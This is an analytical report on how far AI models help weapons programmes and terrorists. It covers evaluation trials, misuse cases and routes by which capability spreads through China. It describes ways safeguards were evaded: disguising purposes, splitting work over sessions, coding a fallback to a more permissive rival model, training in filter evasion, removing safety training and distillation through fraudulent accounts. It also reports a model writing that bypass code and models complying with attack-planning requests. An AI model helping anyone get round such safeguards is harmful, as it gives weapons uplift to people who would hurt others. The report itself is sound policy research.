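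Anthropic's cards for other models report similar results. Anthropic described the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, as limited for people without weapons expertise, and was less sure how far it could speed up people who had it. In September 2026 Anthropic again treated its newest leading model, Mythos 5.1, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saved them meaningful time. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero. No expert thought it matched a world-leading specialist.

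### Precautions and outside checks

Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). OpenAI did something similar in July 2025, when it began to classify its leading models as "High" in biology, the level that concerns meaningful help to novices. OpenAI said at the time that it had no definite evidence that the model could give such help.

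These classifications do not contradict the weak result in Active Site's trial, because the companies rely largely on knowledge tests and expert opinion, and act before anyone has shown that a novice can turn the knowledge into laboratory work.

The definition of a threshold also affects the result. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers models that could substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 and well-resourced actors sounds very much like the old threshold, so the finding that the model fell short of CB-2 partly reflects the new wording. The new version does separate replacing an expert from making one faster. A programme that already has experts gains from either, but one without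 them needs a model that can substitute for them.

Outsiders have checked parts of this work. For Mythos 5, the consulting firm Deloitte assembled a panel of biological defence specialists, and independent experts graded the trials. The non-profit SecureBio and the company Dyno Therapeutics helped create some of the automated tests. But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and one of its officers makes the final decision about the thresholds. An outside specialist who scores one exercise cannot tell whether the company chose the right exercises or weighed them properly.

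The Next Web reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors for eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic missed this large gap when it reviewed its own safeguards for its February risk report. When the company later searched the conversations, it found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". A trust that helps oversee Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the risk reports but, as of August, had not done so.

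Active Site's trial was more independent, but it still had ties to the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers that includes the three companies whose models were tested, helped fund it. The Forum and another funder, Sentinel Bio, each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues consulted the funders about parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. Advance registration and blind assessment also left less room for anyone to influence the result.

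### Why there is almost no nuclear evidence

Nobody has published a comparable trial for nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum's *Research Update* (2026) explains that secrecy is the main reason. At workshops the Forum held in 2025 with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, nuclear specialists said that progress would be difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information.

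An evaluator needs to know the correct answers to grade a model on weapon design, but the answers about the decisive details are likely to be secret. An AI company without access to them cannot write a realistic test or decide what score should cause alarm. A government could supply staff with security clearances, but it would have good reason to keep the results secret too, since a published list of the model's correct answers would help a proliferator.

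The closest historical equivalent is the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which Livermore asked young physicists to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. Livermore could judge the design because its staff knew how real weapons worked, but the experiment had no control group. A weapons laboratory could run a modern version that compared physicists with and without AI, but outsiders would probably learn little from it.

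The Forum avoided this problem by studying the security of civilian nuclear sites. Its specialists named theft of usable nuclear material and sabotage of a plant as the most severe outcomes. They thought AI might help attackers gather scattered public information, plan an attack or deceive staff. The Forum calls these findings preliminary. They come from discussion, and the Forum did not measure whether people do better at such tasks with AI.

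Frontier Model Forum researchers also considered nuclear knowledge less useful to test, because the main obstacle for a malicious actor is getting the material. That priority makes sense for terrorism, but less so for a state that can produce its own material and wants to do so with fewer specialists. The public evidence on that case is still mostly expert opinion, such as Bajema and Zarka's survey. Neither Active Site's result nor Anthropic's tests can fill the gap, because results from work with living cells or chemicals are a poor guide to work with centrifuges.

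## What terrorist groups and weapons makers have done with AI

AI companies can get some evidence from their customers' requests about whether people who want weapons turn to AI and what they use it for. Tests with volunteers cannot show this. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Six of the cases concern conventional weapons and five concern biology. None of these involved Claude Fable or Mythos.

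### The missile group in Yemen

A group in northern Yemen came closest to replacing staff with AI. It was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. According to Anthropic, the group used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, "in place of human software engineers" to write the software that steers and steadies a missile in flight. The group ran several copies of Claude at once and gave each a job, such as writing code, doing research or reviewing what another copy had written.

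The group then test-fired a guided rocket. Within hours, its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong, which suggests the test failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into service.

This is direct evidence that a weapons maker will use a model for work that would otherwise require engineers, but weaker evidence that the model successfully replaced them. Anthropic saw the group's requests but not the rocket, and it acknowledges that it had limited visibility of the wider programme. It probably cannot tell whether the software or the hardware failed, or how many human engineers the group also had. In all four cases where people were building weapons, they already had the hardware and knew how to work with it. Flight software is also relatively easy for a model to help with, because hobbyists publish working autopilots, one of which the group adapted.

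Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests. The group got others through by hiding what the software was for and spreading the work over many sessions. By the time the company closed the accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that ran without Claude, so the closures could not stop it from using any copies it had saved.

Anthropic did not name the group. JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* inferred that it was probably the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, and some later writers state this as fact. If the inference is right, the case is a poor guide to what a terrorist cell could do, because the Houthis hold territory, run a government and have already fired ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia.

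### Paperwork and procurement

Other users gave Claude office work. One in China, whom Anthropic links to a defence manufacturer, used it to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude criticised each draft in the role of a hostile expert. This imitates review by senior staff in weapons laboratories, though nobody outside the project knows whether the criticism was any good.

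In a Russian case, Claude did the kind of work that A. Q. Khan's supplier network needed people to do. A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude find middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong who could obtain European goods, and write to suppliers without revealing the real customer. Together with software that operates a web browser, Claude also collected prices and kept the records for tenders of about 40 items each.

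The goods were dual-use items such as magnetometers, and Anthropic could not confirm that every buyer belonged to the Russian government or defence industry. AI mostly saved clerical and translation work. The case suggests that an AI company will have trouble noticing a supplier network among its customers, because each request for a quotation looks like ordinary trade.

### Virus researchers and a rival's model

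In May 2026 one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, and to study changes that might help it spread or escape the immune system. Such work, called gain-of-function research, can help with vaccines and treatments but can also make a virus more dangerous. The application described the researchers as civilians, but they were to do the work at a military institute.

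The request had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. The platform's developer disguised where the traffic came from. Because Claude's refusals annoyed customers, the developer also built a fallback that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the fallback's code because the developer described it as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the developer was back within days.

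A company's safeguards therefore protect little more than its own product if customers can switch automatically to a rival that is nearly as good. Nobody had to steal a model or smuggle anything. The case is less informative about whether AI can replace human labour, since the researchers were trained virologists with state funding. Anthropic infers that the work had gone beyond a proposal because Claude later helped edit their research papers. Anthropic presumably could not see the rival model's responses.

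Vicens and Baptista (2026), in *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic had broken up "attempts to use its Claude models to develop biological weapons". However, Anthropic calls the people in its biology cases working scientists and does not assert that they intended harm. It also withholds the names of the countries and institutions, so outsiders cannot check its suspicions. Even the scientists might not know what their work is for. In the Soviet biological weapons programme, most of the thousands of researchers believed that they were doing basic or defensive research.

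The other biology cases vary in how much work the model did. A researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with older, weaker models, because filters on the newer ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In another case, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. It supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan, which an experienced scientist would normally provide. But the proposed experiments were about weakening the virus, and no one has reported that the laboratory carried them out.

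Anthropic's filters did not block most of the work in the last two cases. Both cases concerned toxins with possible medical uses, and the company had designed its filters mainly to keep known weapons from novices. Help for skilled scientists is harder to police because a weapons scientist may ask the same questions as a pharmacologist.

Anthropic chose all these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common such use is. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It cannot similarly observe people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

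### Boko Haram

Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, is the best-documented case of a terrorist group using AI in its fighting. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed 27 former members, and the *New York Times* reported her findings in July 2026. Ndagi's *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots, Movies To Refine Attack Tactics, Report Says* relays the newspaper's account. Fighters asked chatbots about battlefield tactics and weapons maintenance, and also took ideas from action films. When a trench around a military base stopped fighters on motorcycles, their commanders asked AI how to cross it.

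Juelich writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that since 2023 the group has used AI to get captured weapons working, make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and improve its security. Some former members said AI had helped them learn to arm drones. A former commander told her that "trial and error can kill you", whereas AI gave accuracy.

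According to ASIS International, factions of the group set up AI teams of five to 20 people, who asked the models questions and passed the answers on to fighters. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek among the products they used. It adds that the Islamic State reportedly trained Boko Haram commanders to get around the safety filters. That training is itself a transfer of expertise, because one group taught another how to get answers out of a model.

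The models seem to have done some of the work of an armourer, a bomb maker and a staff officer. Insurgent groups lose experienced people in these jobs to accidents and enemy fire, so even mediocre advice might be valuable. But a team of up to 20 people is a large commitment for such a group, which suggests that AI did not simply reduce the number of staff.

None of the reported uses involved a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. According to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, researchers on the study said AI served as a "force multiplier" for tactics the group already had. Juelich agrees that the cases fall short of a catastrophe, but in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she called terrorist use of AI a "present and growing national security threat".

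Her interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, so their accounts are good evidence that members used chatbots for these purposes. The accounts are much weaker evidence of how much the chatbots improved the results, because former fighters may misremember or credit AI with a success that had other causes, and there was no similar unit without AI for comparison. The interviewees were last involved in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, so they were describing models far weaker than those available now.

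### Propaganda, plots and court cases

Propaganda is the most visible terrorist use of AI, and it includes a good deal of translation and image-making. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), predicts that propaganda and recruitment will remain among the most important uses. These uses may bring a group more members and money, but they do not replace someone who knows how to make a weapon. Listing them together with weapons-related uses makes the weapons problem look larger than it is.

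Tech Against Terrorism, a London-based organisation that works with technology companies, keeps a list of only those cases in which AI gave operational help. *Guardrails Under Test*, its account of its own research, reports more than 30 such cases, all involving real plots or attacks. They involve at least 11 AI tools and are linked to more than 70 deaths. These links don't show that AI caused the deaths, since many of the attackers might have killed the same people without it.

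Courts have tested few such claims. Las Vegas police said in January 2025 that Matthew Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives before a Tesla Cybertruck blew up outside a hotel there. American investigators said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs that May had asked an AI chat program similar questions. Both men died at the scene, so neither case led to a trial that could examine what the AI had contributed. Even when a chat record proves that someone asked a question, proving that the answer mattered requires knowing what else the person had read and could do.

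### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism also tested how often models would help. It put questions to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that the organisation had identified. It asked each question in three ways: with a stated wish to cause harm, with no stated purpose, and with a claim that the user was a researcher. For comparison, it ran web searches to see what a competent person could find in about the same amount of time.

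Around a third of the responses gave meaningful help beyond what the searches had found. The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. In another 15 per cent of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it anyway. They complied more often when users claimed to be doing research (42 per cent of requests) than when users admitted a harmful aim (17 per cent).

The models refused questions about explosives most often, around 80 per cent of the time, but complied with about two-thirds of requests on subjects such as avoiding detection and planning operations. Developers have evidently put more effort into protecting weapons knowledge than into restricting help with the ordinary work of an armed group, which is what the Boko Haram interviewees say they wanted help with.

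*Guardrails Under Test* found that a third of chatbot responses might help terrorists, not a third of chatbots, as DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) reported. A model that refuses most questions can still answer a few dangerous ones. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public information, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions. *Guardrails Under Test* only describes examples involving explosives, so its results do not establish that nine models would explain how to make a biological weapon.

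Somebody had deliberately removed the safety training from two of the 27 models, and these complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. If every model gave the same number of responses, and nearly all of these two models' answers counted as help, the rate for the other 25 would be about 28 per cent. Most of the models were open-weight, so the sample better represents what a determined person could download than what most people use. Claude and Falcon3, a model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with MiniMax from China close behind, so a model's country of origin did not reliably predict its safety.

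Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures lower bounds because it asked each question once and did not retry after a refusal. That is reasonable for estimating what the models would disclose to a persistent user. But the figures could easily overstate the danger, because the organisation graded only the text of the answers and no one tried to act on them. In Active Site's laboratory trial, many novices failed even with help from good models.

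American government auditors later ran a similar exercise. According to Juelich, the Government Accountability Office reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for attacks, including bombings in American cities. Here too, investigators judged the plans without carrying them out.

### Why terrorists may keep to guns and bombs

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, who wrote the CSIS study, expect the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Exame's *Uma faca de três gumes* (2026) summarises their reasoning. Terrorists work under pressure and with little money, so they prefer methods that are simple, cheap and known to work. Experiments take time and give the security services more chances to notice or infiltrate a group. Guns, improvised explosives and vehicles accounted for more than 80 per cent of recorded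 attacks over the past decade.

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* also finds little evidence that AI has significantly increased what terrorists can do, though it accepts that AI makes some of their work more efficient. *Guardrails Under Test* replies that terrorists' preference for cheap, adaptable tools is a reason to worry about open-weight models. Without its safeguards, such a model can be cheap and serve many purposes, with no company monitoring its use.

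Both sides may be right, because a group can adopt new tools quickly while sticking to familiar weapons. Boko Haram began using chatbots within about a year of ChatGPT's release, and used them to improve its bombs, drones and motorcycle attacks. That record gives little support to the idea that terrorists will ignore AI, or to the idea that access to AI will lead them to biological weapons.

The share of attacks with conventional weapons is also limited as evidence about the future, because it gives every attack equal weight and the concern is a rare event that could kill far more people than a typical one. Groups may also have kept to guns partly because they lacked the skill for anything else. *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* concludes that AI and synthetic biology will probably let educated terrorists create pathogens in ways earlier militants could not.

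A commentary in Breaking Defense (2026) argues from terrorists' habits that AI companies should treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and should hire specialists in terrorism. It also warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to badly designed regulation. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke likewise criticise the more extreme predictions, but they think AI is especially useful to scattered followers of al-Qaeda and the Islamic State because it makes attacks easier to plan. Because conventional attacks are already happening, they would deserve more attention even if the fear of AI-assisted biological weapons proved correct.

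### Predictions that could test the concern

In October 2026, Stephen Casper, Juelich and their co-authors published a Belfer Center paper on the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack. They count an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such a cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur. Casper set out his main expectations in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

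Casper expects the first major attack to rely on either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. If it instead relied on a closed model with strong safeguards, keeping model weights secret would look less useful than he thinks. An attack with a downloaded model would support the concern that the spread of models is dangerous, but investigators might have trouble proving that the attackers used one. No company would have a record of the conversations, so investigators would have to find the evidence on the attackers' own computers.

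They would also have to show that AI made a difference. Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway passed the threshold of 50 casualties without AI. An attack by trained chemists who had merely consulted a chatbot would be much weaker evidence than one by people with no relevant training. Casper mentions an attack in India whose perpetrators, he says, consulted models about poisons such as ricin. He takes it as a sign that models have some dangerous capability, but says nobody knows how much.

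Casper's expectations about timing are harder to test, because he thinks credible risks could arise "within months, or a year or two, if not now", and a risk can be credible without an attack. He is more specific about hacking. He says open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about six months, so one could match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 by around Christmas 2026. Researchers can check that with benchmarks, which would show how quickly one dangerous ability spreads, but not that the ability to make weapons spreads in the same way. A computer attack that cost a billion dollars would meet the paper's definition of a major event even if the attackers knew no biology or chemistry. Casper is less certain about biological and chemical attacks, because researchers publish less about them and no major AI-enabled one has occurred.

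## How frontier capability could pass through China to others

Casper expects the first major AI-enabled attack to involve a model that anyone can download or one with poor safeguards. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest downloadable models, and American officials and companies accuse some of them of copying American models. A capability might therefore move from an American developer to a Chinese one, and then to anyone. Either move could happen in five main ways.

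| Route | What moves | Who decides | Can anyone undo it? | Would anyone notice? | What a third party gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate sharing or sale | Weights, or access to a private service | A government or company | Only if the supplier still runs the model | Perhaps not, if both sides want secrecy | Whatever the first recipient passes on |
| Paid access | Answers | The developer | Yes, by closing accounts | The developer, unless a reseller hides the customer | Answers that have passed the developer's filters |
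| Theft of weights | The whole model | The thief | No | Perhaps late or never | Nothing, unless the thief shares or loses the files |
| Distillation | Some abilities | The copying firm | No, though closing accounts stops further copying | The developer, from patterns in its traffic | Nothing, until the copying firm offers its own model |
| Open release | The whole model | The developer, within its government's rules | No | Everyone sees the release, but nobody sees most of the use | The whole model |

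### Gifts, sales and paid access

A deliberate transfer by a government would most resemble China's help to Pakistan. There seems to be no public evidence that Beijing has given another state or any group an AI model for weapons work. Beijing could later cut off a recipient's access only if it kept the weights to itself and ran the model on its own computers.

The open release of capable general models has left would-be sellers with less to sell, because governments can download these models free. Khan's customers, by contrast, paid millions for designs they could not easily get elsewhere. A supplier network could still charge for a model trained on secret weapons data, or for staff who know how to run a model and check its answers. But a state that had built such a specialised model would have good reason not to share it.

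Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, but resellers do. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes networks of fraudulent accounts that spread customers' requests across Anthropic's own service and third-party cloud platforms. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests from AI developers with those of unrelated customers.

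Such a reseller could hide a procurement agent or a militant as easily as it could hide an AI developer, although Anthropic does not report any hidden agents or militants. Anthropic's filters would still apply to the hidden customer. Chinese developers can keep similar control over customers of their hosted services. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, sells subscriptions to one such service from $18 a month.

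### Stealing the weights

Model weights are files that people can carry. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that also publishes on AI, describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. They had rented servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. That model would have been their own, but a dishonest employee of an American developer could carry the developer's weights in the same way.

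RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security by which attackers a developer could stop. The first level keeps out amateurs. The third should withstand criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders, and the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought no company could yet reach the fifth level, and companies would probably need help from government security agencies to do so.

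When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it aimed to stop most non-state attackers, a standard that corresponds roughly to RAND's third security level. It excluded state programmes that targeted the company specifically, so it did not promise to stop a determined Chinese intelligence operation.

If China stole a frontier model, it would probably keep the theft quiet, because publishing the weights would alert the victim and give the model to China's rivals. The stolen copy would stay with the agency that took it until somebody leaked it, stole it again or decided to share it. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in early 2023, when somebody posted the weights on a public forum within about a week of Meta giving them to approved researchers.

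### What Chinese firms are said to have copied

Distillation requires only a model's answers, not its weights. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of using it on Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

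The firms mostly sought Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and operating other software. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have produced them, which makes useful training material. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, so no single account had to look suspicious. Anthropic says it identified the firms from internet addresses and account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

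Anthropic published its conclusions without the supporting records or the firms' side. It also competes with these firms, and it uses the episode to defend American limits on chip exports, arguing that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying.

The security argument also depends on the claim that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a firm that collects answers about coding has no need to teach its model to refuse anything. But a Chinese developer that can train its model to avoid political subjects could also train it to refuse help with weapons. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to prepare safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably so that its own models would avoid such subjects.

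80,000 Hours repeats a later and larger accusation, Anthropic's claim that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. It also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models. Based on computing power alone, China should be about 13 months behind, but its best models trail by about six and a half months. Distillation might explain the difference, but so might Chinese engineers' skill at getting more out of each chip.

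Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the accusation, without a reply from Moonshot, and suggests that distillation may pass on fewer dangerous skills than ordinary ones. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions, so a firm that collects Claude's answers will get few about hacking. Kimi K3's results fit this explanation, since it is strong in general but much weaker at hacking. If the same is true of biology and chemistry, which Anthropic also filters, safeguards on a hosted model may limit what models distilled from it can learn.

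A developer can also teach a model dangerous skills without copying another developer's model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further on a wider range of tasks, some of which rewarded it for finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the new model's score on a test of exploiting such flaws more than doubled, a larger gain than Z.ai had intended.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and open release

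Open release spreads a capability furthest, because it gives everybody the whole model at once. Users can also remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

Running a large model is harder than downloading it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, or weights, which would take up about 750 gigabytes in the compact form that American government testers used for GLM-5.2, a model with the same architecture. That is far too much for a home computer's graphics card, but a single rented server with eight advanced chips could hold it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs several times as much memory. People without the hardware can pay a hosting company to run the model at a low price. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, estimates that a long simulated cyberattack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and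 about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The Wire China reports that within a day the model had displaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking of models for web programming. Before Moonshot published the weights, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested the model's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the best American models, which the institutes tested with the models' filters off.

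One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Another test, ExploitBench, used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks in either test.

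Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

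CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports more mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to exploit a flaw without stating a malicious purpose. This may explain the difference from SaferAI's result, because a dual-use task usually has an innocent reading. The model answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. It is evidently willing to help with biology, but CAISI graded only how much it disclosed and did not check whether its answers were right.

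### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests of AI models into one index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Kimi K2.6, for example, came out in April 2026 and scored slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was then five months old.

In July, AISI put the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI treats the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and it warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

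A weapons programme needs scientific ability more than hacking ability, and in science the gap may be smaller. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview at 92.9. All the models in that comparison scored above 90, so the test hardly separates them. On science olympiad problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 and Mythos Preview 83.0. Neither test measures whether a model can help someone in a laboratory.

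Open-weight models have passed the level of general capability at which Anthropic began applying stronger safeguards against weapons misuse. Claude Opus 4, the first model to get those safeguards, scored 143 on Epoch AI's index, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 152. A higher general score does not establish equal ability in biology, and Anthropic was acting as a precaution. But if that precaution was reasonable in May 2025, it is also reasonable to be concerned that, since at least April 2026, anyone has been able to download a model with greater general ability and without Anthropic's filters or account checks.

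### A worked example with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Adding the four-to-seven-month lag to that date puts an open-weight equivalent between early August and early November. With the longer lag of 2025, it might not have appeared until February 2027.

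CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2, released in June, at 21.4 per cent. Kimi K3 reached 32 per cent in July. Z.ai then reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, which it had launched by mid-August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company planned to withhold the weights for about two weeks while it and selected security partners tested the model. Including that delay, an open-weight model nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in about five months, which is within the predicted range.

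But Z.ai tested its own model, and CAISI used its own version of the test, so the small difference between 54.4 and 57.2 is not reliable. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch's broader index of hacking ability and finds that GLM-5.3 matches the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks GLM-5.3 does cross the Mythos threshold. The lag predicted the date fairly well if Lambert is right, and was somewhat too short if Epoch's index is the better measure. In either case the closed frontier had advanced, since Claude Mythos 5 scored 78 in Z.ai's own comparison.

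The test results do not show how much damage a downloadable Mythos would do. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, Lambert saw little public sign of harm, and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had become open-weight in April. He became less confident after a wave of critical software flaws and reported hacks in October. He also describes Epoch staff using GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from a visitor's computer through the Firefox browser. It is unclear how many of the October incidents involved an open-weight model.

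In November the Israeli company A Security published a test in which two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, matched or beat five closed models from Google, OpenAI and xAI at finding flaws the company had planted in web applications built for the test. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, the models worked inside the company's own attack software. The comparison also left out Anthropic's models, so it does not show that open-weight models have reached the frontier.

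These dates are only a loose guide to weapons expertise. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June and treats it as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. With the same lag, a comparable open-weight model would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. A hacking benchmark could not confirm that such a model gives the same help with weapons, and nobody appears to have published trials like Anthropic's with an open-weight model.

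### Whether the route has to run through China

The Chinese government has its own reasons to keep weapons expertise from terrorists. It blamed separatists from Xinjiang for the 2014 attack at Kunming railway station, where attackers with knives killed 31 people. In the Brookings essays, Qi Haotian describes preventing AI-enabled harm by non-state actors as a matter of China's own security rather than a concession to a rival. Qi does not speak for Beijing, however, and official policy has competing aims. The day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. In the same speech, The Wire China reports, he warned about how fast AI is advancing, and Beijing may still limit releases.

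If a Chinese military laboratory builds or steals a frontier model, it will presumably guard it, and a terrorist group would need a leak or a willing official to get it. Khan's network provided such a route for nuclear technology. AI models usually spread because a company publishes them to attract users, with no particular third party in mind. The concern about onward transfer therefore applies much more to Chinese companies publishing their models than to what the Chinese state possesses.

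American companies publish weights too, and Epoch AI's table includes Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The OpenAI model, from August 2025, scores 141 on the index, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Kimi K2.6 scores close to Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025. A group that could download Kimi K2.6 instead of gpt-oss-120b therefore gained about nine months of progress, but it had access to a fairly capable model either way.

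The groups in the documented cases did not need Chinese weights. The missile builders in Yemen used Claude, and Boko Haram's members reportedly used five American chatbots as well as DeepSeek. In the Brookings essays, Kyle Chan writes that malicious users could look for the least restrictive model in either country, which he calls "safety arbitrage." American safeguards are stricter on average in CAISI's tests, which gives such users a reason to prefer Chinese models, but a determined user can try models from both countries.

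Chinese models have also become hard to separate from ordinary software. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, written for *Scientific American*, that seven of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese open-weight models. Defenders depend on them too. After an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company investigated with a Chinese open-weight model because American commercial ones refused to analyse some of the malicious code.

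Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall he doubts that American limits on access could stop capable models from spreading. Chinese limits would probably achieve more, because Chinese firms publish the strongest open-weight models. If those firms stopped publishing, the copies already in circulation would remain but fall further behind with each new closed model.

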